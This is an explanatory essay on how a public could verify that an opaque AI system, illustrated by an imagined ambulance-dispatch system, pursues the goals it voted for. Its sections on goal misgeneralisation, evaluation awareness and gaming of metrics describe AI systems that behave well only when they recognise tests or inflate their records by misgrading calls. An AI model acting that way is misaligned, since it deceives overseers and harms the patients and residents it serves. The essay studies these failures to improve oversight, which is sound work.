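# Verifying that an opaque AI system pursues the goals a public has set for it

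## Setting an AI system's ends by vote, and what would then need checking

Many AI systems in use today are opaque, meaning that nobody, including their makers, can explain in terms a person could follow why a given input led to a given output. The opacity comes from machine learning, in which developers pick a family of mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a training process that changes those numbers until the outputs score well on a set of examples. Developers do not write out the rules the system will apply, and the resulting system may work very well and still contain nothing that reads like a reason. Democracies ordinarily expect whoever exercises public power to give reasons, so opaque systems in government, or on public roads, raise a problem of accountability.

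The public could set an AI system's goals instead of demanding explanations of how it works. David Weinberger, a writer on technology and senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued for this in a 2018 op-ed for Wired, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*. As Quartz reported, Weinberger held that people can understand a model only if it is reduced to a few variables, which removes what made machine learning worth using. Regulators should therefore ask what developers have optimised a system to do and whether it does it. A legislature can decide whether a driverless car should put speed ahead of safety, or save one life if two other people would die, without understanding neural networks. Companies can then build systems to follow those decisions.

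Weinberger's main example is a fleet of self-driving cars built to reduce road deaths. The United States had 37,461 road deaths in 2016, according to *USDOT Releases 2016 Fatal Traffic Crash Data* (2017) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. In a talk that the trade site RTInsights covered in *Cracking Open AI's "Black Box" Versus Keeping the Lid Shut*, he asked his audience to imagine that such cars cut yearly deaths from 40,000 to 5,000, and that a rule requiring every car to be fully explicable would raise them to 12,000, which is 7,000 more deaths a year. The numbers are invented, and crash data from real driverless fleets came later. His argument is strong where making a system explicable does worsen its performance, but on many tasks a simple model that people can read does about as well as a complex one.

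Weinberger wants the results to respect constraints such as fairness, as well as to lower the total. In a later interview, Imaginize World's *David Weinberger transcript*, he said that AI models can be "wildly unfair", sometimes in ways nobody notices, and that people who try to fix an unfair model find perhaps a dozen kinds of fairness and no good way to choose among them. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that hardly anyone would accept a steep rise in road deaths among schoolchildren, even if total deaths fell. So the goal a public adopts will usually be a target with conditions attached. Weinberger did not always set explanation aside, since he was one of the Harvard group behind Gershman, Kortz and colleagues (2017), who held that the law can, and sometimes should, demand explanations from AI systems.

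In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue that US agencies could let inscrutable algorithms determine decisions and still meet their existing legal duty to give reasons, because courts have never asked for a full account of how an official reached a conclusion. What an agency must disclose depends on the legal test. Under the weakest test, it only has to disclose the outcome variable (the quantity the algorithm predicts) and the objective function (the formula that training optimises). An agency that decides an individual's case should also show that person the data it holds on them, report how often the algorithm errs on test data, and release the results of checks that the software ran correctly. An agency that makes rules must justify its choice of objective and validate that the algorithm achieves it, although Coglianese and Lehr note that courts sometimes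 let agencies skip the validation. They compare the algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a business for storing food too warm generally only has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it properly.

### From the vote to the street

Much of the difficulty with Weinberger's proposal appears only with systems that act, unlike a thermometer, which does one thing. In an imaginary example, a city lets an AI system dispatch its ambulances. The system uses emergency calls, traffic and vehicle positions to decide where to send each crew and where idle crews should wait. Before it starts, residents vote that its goal should be to minimize deaths and lasting injuries from medical emergencies, without serving any district much worse than the rest.

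A ratified objective is a goal, like this one, that a public has adopted by a democratic procedure. Officials and engineers turn it into a specification, the written or formal version that developers work from. Developers turn the specification into a training signal, the score that training pushes the system to raise. Training gives the system a learned objective, which is whatever the system actually pursues. The system then acts in a real city and produces results. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

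Suppose officials write the specification as "reach nine in ten urgent calls within eight minutes". Even if every later step goes perfectly, people can still die because of that wording. An arrival after nine minutes counts the same as one after forty, so the target gives the system no reason to hurry to a patient whom no crew can reach in eight. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind described this kind of gap in 2018 when they distinguished a designer's wishes from the design specification. According to Analytics India Magazine, they illustrated it with King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for.

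A sound specification can also be turned into a poor score. For example, the specification might require a crew at the patient's side, but developers who have only satellite positions for the vehicles might base the score on when the ambulance stops at the address. In a tower block, the crew could still have twenty floors to climb. The score doesn't include that climb, so training on it will produce a system that doesn't account for the climb either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the objective used in training fails to capture what people intended.

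An AI system can learn a different goal from the one residents voted for, even when its training score measures that goal exactly. Suppose most severe emergencies in the years covered by the training data happened in the old centre. A system that keeps idle ambulances near the centre would then score about as well as one that keeps them near wherever the next severe call is likely, so training would do little to favour one over the other. If the city builds a large retirement estate on its northern edge years later, the two systems will start to behave differently, and only then will the city find out which one it has.

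*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps the capabilities its intended goal requires but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Training selects a function by its score on the training data. Misgeneralisation can occur when two settings of the parameters yield functions that both score well on that data but differ on the data the system meets later. Which function training produces depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

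Their clearest demonstration used a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot moved through the same space in the correct order, and the agent earned reward only for correct visits. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it, steering skilfully round the obstacles but incurring repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. It had learned to follow its partner, although the reward was correctly specified.

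The last link, from learned objective to results, can fail for reasons unrelated to the system's aims. If a flood closes two bridges and the hospitals run out of beds, deaths can rise even though the system is pursuing the right objective. Deaths can also fall while the system pursues the wrong one, for example if the city puts defibrillators in every shop.

Coglianese and Lehr move quickly from the disclosed goal to the one the system pursues. They write that disclosing the outcome variable and the objective function will reveal the goal and also show that it was "that very goal that the algorithm in fact attempted to achieve". Disclosure will show the training signal, meaning what training rewarded, but not the learned objective. This omission may do little harm for a tool that makes a single kind of forecast, since an agency can compare the forecasts with the facts and correct the tool.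 The same can't be assumed of a dispatch system that acts all day in a changing city.

### Good results, good conduct under test, and the right aim

A resident who asks whether the dispatch system "works" may be asking about its results, such as whether fewer people are dying and whether any district lags behind. The question could also be about rules, such as whether the system sends the nearest suitable crew to calls staged by inspectors, whatever the caller's address. Or the resident may want to know whether the system's learned objective matches the one the city voted for. A yes to any one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others.

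A claim that a system is "really trying" to achieve a goal can be about its behaviour alone. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour in one setting, so on this reading a claim about what the system is trying to do is largely a claim about what it would do in settings nobody has yet observed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a richer notion of goals as represented inside the network, which would at least give an inspector something to look for.

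Even if deaths are down and the staged calls go well, a public has reason to care about the system's aim, because cities change and a capable system helps change them. If nothing changed, perhaps the public wouldn't need to care, since the system that stays near the old centre saves about as many lives as the one the city wanted.

Shah and colleagues show the second effect in a simple grid game. An agent gains points for collecting apples and loses them when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so a strong preference for shields helped it score. When they let it play for 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. The agent itself, rather than any alteration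 to the game, had removed the conditions in which the learned goal and the intended one led to similar behavior.

Longer training episodes fixed the problem. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200 steps. This is encouraging, but the developers could lengthen the episodes because they knew which situation was missing from training, and a city cannot train its dispatch system in advance on every power it may one day have.

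Suppose the city later lets the system grade calls by urgency, a job that human call-takers used to do. A system that aims to save lives and one that aims to record good response times may have behaved identically for the previous decade. Once it controls the grading, the second system can improve its record by marking hard-to-reach calls as not urgent. Ten years of logs contain no examples of this, because the system could not grade calls then. Making the system more capable would not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a better model of the world reduces simple mistakes, but if the system's learned standard of success is skewed, it also makes the system better at planning towards the wrong goal.

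### Ways of checking

Weinberger's own approach is outcome monitoring, which judges a system by indicators of its results without looking inside it. An indicator is a measured quantity that stands in for the ratified objective, as recorded road deaths stand in for road safety. Behavioural tests put the system in constructed situations and compare its actions with the rules. An alignment audit examines the system's aims directly, by systematically investigating whether it has objectives that its developers or the public did not intend, including hidden objectives, which the system does not disclose when asked.

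What testers and auditors can learn about an AI system depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they can only query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its inner workings, such as its parameters and the activity inside the network as it runs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. The paper finds that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it to see what emerges.

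Black-box tests cover only the queries the auditor thought to make, and their results show how a system would behave in practice only if it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for behaviour that depends on signs of being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore claims too much when it says that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is part of its argument that every auditor should have at least black-box access.

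In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take the view of engineers of safety-critical computer systems. They argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system, and that assurance also requires a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation. Weinberger was willing to do without much the same understanding, even for ambulances and cars, where people want very high confidence.

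To confirm the aim, the city needs to know what the system steers towards, which is a single fact, though a difficult one to establish. It doesn't need an explanation of every decision, such as why one ambulance went to a particular street. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives a general limit on explanation: no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted capability, explanations that humans can understand and negligible error in those explanations. This result is about explaining models, and it leaves open whether an auditor could establish the objective alone. That depends partly on identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence is compatible with only one hypothesis about the objective. Before the retirement estate was built, the city's evidence was compatible with at least two hypotheses.

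All of these routes also have to deal with the capability gap, the difference in ability between a system and its overseers. While the gap is small, an experienced dispatcher can look at an odd decision and say whether it was a mistake. But a system far better than any dispatcher might leave a crew idle two streets from a stroke patient and send another from across the river. The dispatcher can't tell whether the system has forecast a cardiac arrest near the idle crew or has gone wrong, and the annual death count combines the effects of that choice with those of thousands of others. Methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems are called scalable oversight. They usually use other AI systems to help, and somebody would then have to check those systems' aims too. Some writers add that ordinary citizens must take part in this checking, since a public that only takes an expert's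 word has not confirmed anything itself.

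## What theory says about reading a goal from behaviour

Until the retirement estate opened, the city could not tell from the dispatch record which of two goals the system was pursuing, and more records of the same kind would not have helped. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning and have studied it since the 1990s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the system is trained to behave in ways that earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it as a way to teach machines by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. A public that wants to know an AI system's learned objective has the same question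 about an artificial system.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The usual setting consists of states of the world, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In the simplest version of the problem, which is easier than any a real inspector will face, the observer knows the whole policy and how the world works, and can assume that the policy is the best possible one for the agent's reward.

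Even then, Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. One is zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good and therefore optimal. A blog post on their paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one achieves little, because this excludes the zero reward but admits rewards arbitrarily close to it. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. This is useful for training a robot, but it doesn't show which reward the agent really has, because the rule chooses among rewards that all fit the evidence.

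Some of the ambiguity has an exact form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies alone. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When action *a* moves the agent from state *s* to state *s′*, add the discounted potential of the new state and subtract the potential of the old one:

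R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run the additions cancel, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change that. Suppose the potential is 10 when a crew is in the old centre and 0 when it is elsewhere, with γ at 0.99. The addition is then 9.9 when the crew arrives, −0.1 for each step it stays and −10 when it leaves. A system that maximised the altered reward perfectly would send every ambulance to the same place as one that maximised the original, even though anyone who read the altered reward function would think the system favoured the centre.

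Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when such ambiguity matters. They compared the reward functions that even infinite data from a given source cannot distinguish with those that a user needs to distinguish. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in use. Potential-based shaping is harmless for an optimal agent because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

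Other ambiguities are harmless only while the world works as it did when the data were collected. Skalse and colleagues describe a change that alters the rewards for particular outcomes but keeps each action's expected reward the same. Under this change, an outcome that cannot currently happen can have any reward. The dispatch system's record from the years before it could grade calls is therefore compatible with an enormous reward for marking urgent calls as non-urgent.

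An inspector could respond by building a simulated city in which the system does grade calls. This works in principle, because earlier research by Amin and Singh found that observing an optimal agent under every possible set of environmental rules removes this kind of ambiguity, leaving only differences of scale that do not affect choices. But the inspector would have to think of the relevant environments, the system would have to choose optimally in them, and it would have to behave in the simulation as it does in the city.

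### Different aims or bad planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the argument also applies to other agents. They divided an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that would produce that policy from that reward, such as one that produces it regardless of the reward.

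Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour, as most people would, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One describes an agent that wants nothing and just carries out its policy. Another describes a perfectly rational agent whose only desire, in each state, is to do whatever it does. Both require little more than a description of the policy, and every adequate explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy.

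Worse, any explanation can be turned into another of nearly the same length by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it again before planning. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. So simplicity alone can't distinguish a dispatch system that tries to save lives, with moderate skill, from one that tries to lose them and gets every decision backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument relies on the fact that nobody would take the backwards dispatcher seriously. People dismiss such explanations because they share assumptions about what agents tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. However, their result depends on a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little space, and they offer only qualitative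 arguments that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A city also knows things about its dispatch system that nobody knows about a human being, such as the training signal and the training data. This knowledge makes the backwards dispatcher very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out subtler possibilities, as the example of the agent that learned to follow its partner showed.

Confusing aims with errors matters most when the system is much more capable than its overseers. While the gap is small, an experienced dispatcher's sense of competent planning serves as a normative assumption. A much better system makes fewer mistakes, so its behaviour is closer to optimal for its goal. Overseers could use this to infer the goal only if they could work out what optimal behaviour looks like for each candidate goal, in a job the system does far better than they do.

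### When a system can recognise a test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) drops that assumption and asks what a test could still establish. In his framework, an evaluation regime is a testing protocol that exposes a finite set of interactions between tester and system. An alignment hypothesis describes how the system would behave in every possible interaction. The system may base its actions on a signal as well as on the interaction so far. This counts as evaluation awareness if the signal carries any information about whether a test is under way.

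The definition applies whether or not the system intends to hide anything. If inspectors always stage their calls from the same few council phones during office hours, the definition covers a system that has come to treat such calls differently for some unrelated reason.

Santos-Grueiro calls a hypothesis verifiable under a regime if no other hypothesis would give the same probabilities to all the data the regime could produce. His theorem assumes that testers observe only a finite set of interactions, that the hypotheses under consideration include systems that can condition on the signal, and that at least two different hypotheses agree on everything within the tests but diverge somewhere outside them. No test within the regime can then tell those hypotheses apart. The probability of any test record depends on how the tester acts, how the signal behaves during tests, and the system's policy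 given both. These are identical under the two hypotheses, so every possible record has the same probability under both.

Much of the conclusion follows from assuming that such a pair of hypotheses exists. Since nobody can test every input, one could construct similar pairs even for a system that couldn't tell when it was being tested. But if a system can tell, further testing may stop helping. If the city worries about floods, it can add floods to its tests. To see how the system acts when it doesn't detect a test, however, the city has to disguise one. To show that suitable policies exist in real networks, Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow one policy when it was told it was being evaluated and another when it was told it was deployed.

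He illustrates the danger with a simulated grid in which an agent must cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails always flank the bridge in the tests but appear half the time in deployment. A careful agent avoids the lava regardless of the guardrails, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut whenever they are scarce. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%. The designer wrote the conditional rule by hand, so the figures don't measure how often training would produce such an agent, but they show that an agent can pass nearly all of a very large number of tests and still fail often in deployment.

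The paper also derives a more useful result for people who design tests. Let *I* be the information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in testing or deployment, with each equally likely beforehand. Let *V* be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If a system can do no better than chance at telling a test from ordinary work, *I* is zero and its behaviour must be the same in both settings. If its observations let it guess correctly 55% of the time, it has about 0.007 bits of information, and the formula allows a difference of up to 12 percentage points. Inspectors therefore benefit from making tests more like ordinary work, even if the resemblance is imperfect. But *I* covers every clue available to the system, including clues the inspectors have never noticed, and a system much more capable than its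 inspectors could well find more of them.

Santos-Grueiro still sees a use for behavioural testing, which finds real failures and measures compliance under the conditions tested. He does not claim that a compliant system is probably deceptive. The goal might be identifiable from behaviour if the system were too simple to respond to context. He suggests that white-box access could separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, provided they involve different internal computations, but he does not claim that present methods for reading those computations are good enough to guarantee anything.

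### Twenty tests passed

A theorem about what cannot be identified leaves open how much a good test record should reassure anyone. Suppose the city thinks there is a 10% chance that its dispatch system follows the rules only when it recognises a test, and a 90% chance that it always follows them. The system passes 20 tests. If it is the conditional kind, and breaks the rules in every test it fails to recognise, it passes each test with probability *r*, the share of tests it recognises. Treating the tests as independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is the conditional kind:

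0.1 × r²⁰ ÷ (0.1 × r²⁰ + 0.9)

| Share of tests the system would recognise | Probability it is conditional after 20 passes | Passes needed to bring this down to about 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 20 |
| 99% | 8.3% | 210 |
| 99.9% | 9.8% | about 2,100 |
| 100% | 10% | no number is enough |

At 90% recognition, 20 passes change the city's estimate considerably. At 99% they barely change it, and the city needs about ten times as many passes for the same reassurance. At 100% the city learns nothing from the tests, because both kinds of system are certain to pass.

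Two assumptions in the example favour the tester. The first is that a conditional system misbehaves in every test it fails to recognise. If it misbehaved in only one in ten of those tests, a system that recognised 90% of tests would produce the same figures as the 99% row. The second is that the system recognises each test independently of the others. If all the tests shared a feature that could reveal them, the system might instead have a 90% chance of recognising all 20 and a 10% chance of recognising none. Twenty passes would then lower the probability only to 9.1%, and another thousand tests with the same feature would not lower it further.

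Researchers can measure how often real models recognise tests. The 10% is harder to estimate, because in the bottom row of the table no amount of test behaviour could correct it. A city would have to base that number on other evidence, such as how the developers trained the system or what auditors find inside it.

### Whether a proof could settle it

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no general method for proving alignment over every possible input can be sound, complete and tractable, even if the auditor has white-box access to the entire network. A sound method never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete method never rejects an aligned one. A tractable method has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal claims that a method can have any two of these properties.

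Verifying a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, can take an impractical amount of computation. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties is NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and that total otherwise. Every known method for NP-complete problems can become impractically slow as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that no method avoids this. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always judge correctly whether any given program's behaviour has a particular property, unless the property belongs to all programs or to none. Agarwal notes that deployed language models do not strictly fall under Rice's theorem, because they have fixed context windows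 and finite numerical precision. Verifying them is limited instead by the amount of computation required.

Agarwal presents the other argument, about finite evidence, as a limit on every tractable procedure, but it limits only black-box testing. It uses a toy system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every number outside the gap between them, so an inspector who never queries that gap can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. Any finite set of queries leaves gaps like this. But an inspector with white-box access could read the threshold directly.

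*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that alignment cannot be verified in general even though real computers are finite. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no general algorithm can certify safety properties across all possible finite machines. The paper also shows that certifying a system before it improves itself is not enough, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a certified property will survive the system's next self-modification. On this argument, appointing a second AI system as supervisor does not help, since any supervisor general enough for the job raises the same question.

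These theorems rule out a verifier that works for every system, but a city buying one dispatch system only needs to verify that one. Programmers have proved particular programs correct despite Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, although it may take too many resources to be practical. Großmann (2026) likewise points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the hardness results concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

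A public can also accept a method that is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes rejects a system that is fine. The developer then has to redesign the system, which is expensive but rarely disastrous. Agarwal gives an example using a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast and sound method certified areas covering up to 49% of the region and returned no verdict on larger ones. It may have been right not to certify some of those, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. A city could decline to use the system outside the certified area.

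Making a network narrow isn't enough to make it easy to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for feedforward ReLU networks four units wide with a simple convex set of permitted inputs. The proof spreads a long computation over many layers, so a designer would have to limit depth as well, and a network both narrow and shallow can do very little. Agarwal reports that exact methods are practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. The city might therefore put a small, verified controller between the dispatch system and the ambulances to block any order that would leave a district without a crew. It could also freeze the approved version and treat each update as a new system. This would avoid Gumbau Mezquita's result about self-modification, but the system couldn't learn while in use.

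None of this yet verifies the system's aim. "Never leave a district without a crew" is a property of orders, and a verified controller can enforce it whatever goal the system behind it is pursuing. To prove that the system pursues the goal residents voted for, somebody would first have to express what pursuing that goal means as a mathematical condition on the network. A mistake in that condition would remain even if AI systems produced the proof and a program checked every line. A proof restricted to expected conditions has a similar weakness. Agarwal observes that it is harder to ensure the certified region covers real use than to do the verification itself. The city would have drawn that region from maps that did not show a retirement estate.

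### The Federal Reserve's inflation target

Economists face a version of this problem with central banks, and in the case of the US Federal Open Market Committee they later got to read the deliberations. The committee, which sets interest rates, had no official inflation target until January 2012, when it announced one of 2%. Before then, outsiders had to infer its target from its decisions and from what happened to prices. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty applies here. If inflation averages 2%, the committee may want 2%, or it may want less and keep overshooting. To choose between these readings from interest-rate decisions, an economist needs a model of the economy and some idea of how the committee thought the economy worked.

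Shapiro and Wilson (2019), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, avoided this by using transcripts of the committee's internal meetings. They estimated its objective from the sentiment members expressed there, without assuming a model of the economy or using the committee's policy actions. Over 2000 to 2013, they found an implicit inflation target of about 1½%, below average inflation in that period. The committee's objective also depended strongly on economic growth and the stock market, and less on its view of the economy's spare capacity. This contradicted the conventional wisdom about the committee's goals.

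The transcripts also contain plain statements of the target. Shapiro and Wilson quote Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, telling the committee in March 2007 that she remained comfortable with a long-run objective of 1½% for core inflation. *The Evolution of the FOMC's Explicit Inflation Target* (2019) traces how the consensus among members rose to 2% by 2009, well before the Fed announced its target.

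The half-point difference between the estimated target and the announced one is not evidence that the committee misled anyone about its target in 2012. Most of the estimate covers years before the committee announced a number, and its members changed their minds over that time. Comparing the estimate with actual inflation is more informative. Anyone who had inferred the target from average inflation would have put it too high, and might have thought the committee was meeting its goal when it was missing it. The estimate came from the committee's private deliberations, which also revealed a concern with the stock market that few outsiders had given due weight.

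The Fed's transcripts were favourable material because committee members were arguing with colleagues in ordinary economic language and had to state their aims to make their case. Even so, members knew that the Fed would publish the transcripts about five years later, which may have made them more guarded, and the public could check the target only long after the decisions had taken effect. The nearest equivalents in an AI system are the reasoning that some models write out before they answer and the activity inside the network. Before relying on either, an auditor would have to establish that it reflects the goal the system is pursuing.

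## What measured outcomes can and cannot show

Monitoring outcomes avoids most of the difficulty of inferring a system's goal from its behaviour, provided the figures are a good guide to what the public wanted. A regulator who judges driverless cars by road deaths doesn't need to know what objective the cars have learned, much as voters can judge a government without knowing what its ministers privately want.

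### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law hardly applies if the city only monitors its ambulance response times, but it starts to matter when the city trains the dispatch system on those times or renews the developer's contract because of them.

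In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the model, paying for the measured tasks draws attention away from the rest. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics expected to reduce the time teachers spent encouraging curiosity and teaching good writing.

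To see how large the effect can be, suppose the dispatch system has 10 units of crew time to divide between reaching patients quickly (*m*) and treating them carefully on arrival (*u*). Public value is √m + √u, so time spent on either activity adds value, but each extra unit adds less. The city records only arrival times, so its indicator is √m.

| What the system maximises | m | u | Indicator | Public value |
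|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public value | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Public value, with the indicator counted twice | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| The indicator alone | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving all the crew time to *m* raises the indicator by 41% and cuts public value by 29%. Anyone who sees only the indicator will think the service has improved. Counting the indicator twice, as in the middle row, cuts public value by only about 5%, so most of the loss comes from going further and moving all the crew time to *m*.

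The city could add indicators, such as how patients are doing a month later. This works if the indicators together cover everything residents care about. If they don't, the system can still raise its scores by neglecting whatever is unmeasured. The city also has to pay for each measurement and decide how much weight to give it.

Another remedy is for the city to keep many kinds of records and draw lots at the end of the year to decide which one counts. If *m* and *u* were equally likely to be drawn, the expected score would be half the public value, so the system would do best by dividing the time evenly. But the lottery can only pick something that somebody recorded, and developers can't tune a system to a score they don't yet know. The method also stops working if the system learns to predict the draw.

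Holmstrom and Milgrom's own remedy is to weaken the incentive. They note that contracts for home remodelling rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. They argue that such a reward would lead builders to neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which nobody can measure well. They prove that if the work is worthless without some unmeasurable task, the best contract in their model pays only a fixed wage.

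The drawback of a weak incentive is lost effort. If removing the bonus halved the crew time in the example to 5 units, split evenly, public value would be 3.16, the same as when all 10 units went to the indicator. The proof also assumes that the worker will do a fair amount without a bonus and will follow the employer's wishes when they have no personal stake. For an AI system, the second assumption is a large part of what the city hoped to check.

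They also suggest splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. The city could let the system choose which crew to send while salaried paramedics decide how long to stay with each patient. This protects treatment but loses any benefit of having the system plan both together.

A better defence of indicators than these remedies is that Goodhart's law is sometimes weak. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. It finds that the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring options depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If goal and discrepancy both follow the normal distribution, which makes large discrepancies extremely rare, the correlation fades very slowly as selection becomes stricter. In this case, if discrepancies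 are typically a quarter the size of the variation in the goal, the paper's formula suggests that selecting the top one in 3,000 options by the measure is still roughly safe.

If huge discrepancies between the measure and the goal are more common than equally huge values of the goal, selecting hard on the measure mostly selects for error, and pushing the measure further can make the real result worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such cases is that even if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99, it may be unwise to select more narrowly than the top 14%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimising the measure remains useful in the opposite case, where extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies.

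The city can therefore rely fairly heavily on response times if their errors come from clocks that are a few seconds off, but not if cancelling a call records a response time of zero, because a system under enough pressure to lower response times is likely to start cancelling calls. Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found the same kind of effect when extreme values of both the goal and the discrepancy were rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the more worrying possibility that an algorithm that changes its surroundings may create the large discrepancies itself, in which case tests on old data would miss them.

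### Counting harms that rarely happen

Suppose the city has found an honest indicator that nobody is trying to inflate. It may still have to wait a very long time for an answer if the harm is rare. Let R be the probability of a failure in one trial. If trials are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − R)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R, a tester needs a run so long that a system with rate R would complete it cleanly with probability no greater than 1 − C:

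(1 − R)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − R) is very close to −R when R is small, gives

n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / R

To be 95% confident that a system fails less often than once in N trials on average, a tester needs about 3N trials with no failures.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Driverless Future, a commentary site, objected that the rate should count fatal crashes, not deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This would raise the requirement by about a tenth.

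Those 275 million miles would be enough only if the cars had a perfect record. If their death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the tester would have to observe about 96 deaths. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, the tester would need about 11 billion miles if they were 20% safer and 215 billion if they were only 5% safer. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are.

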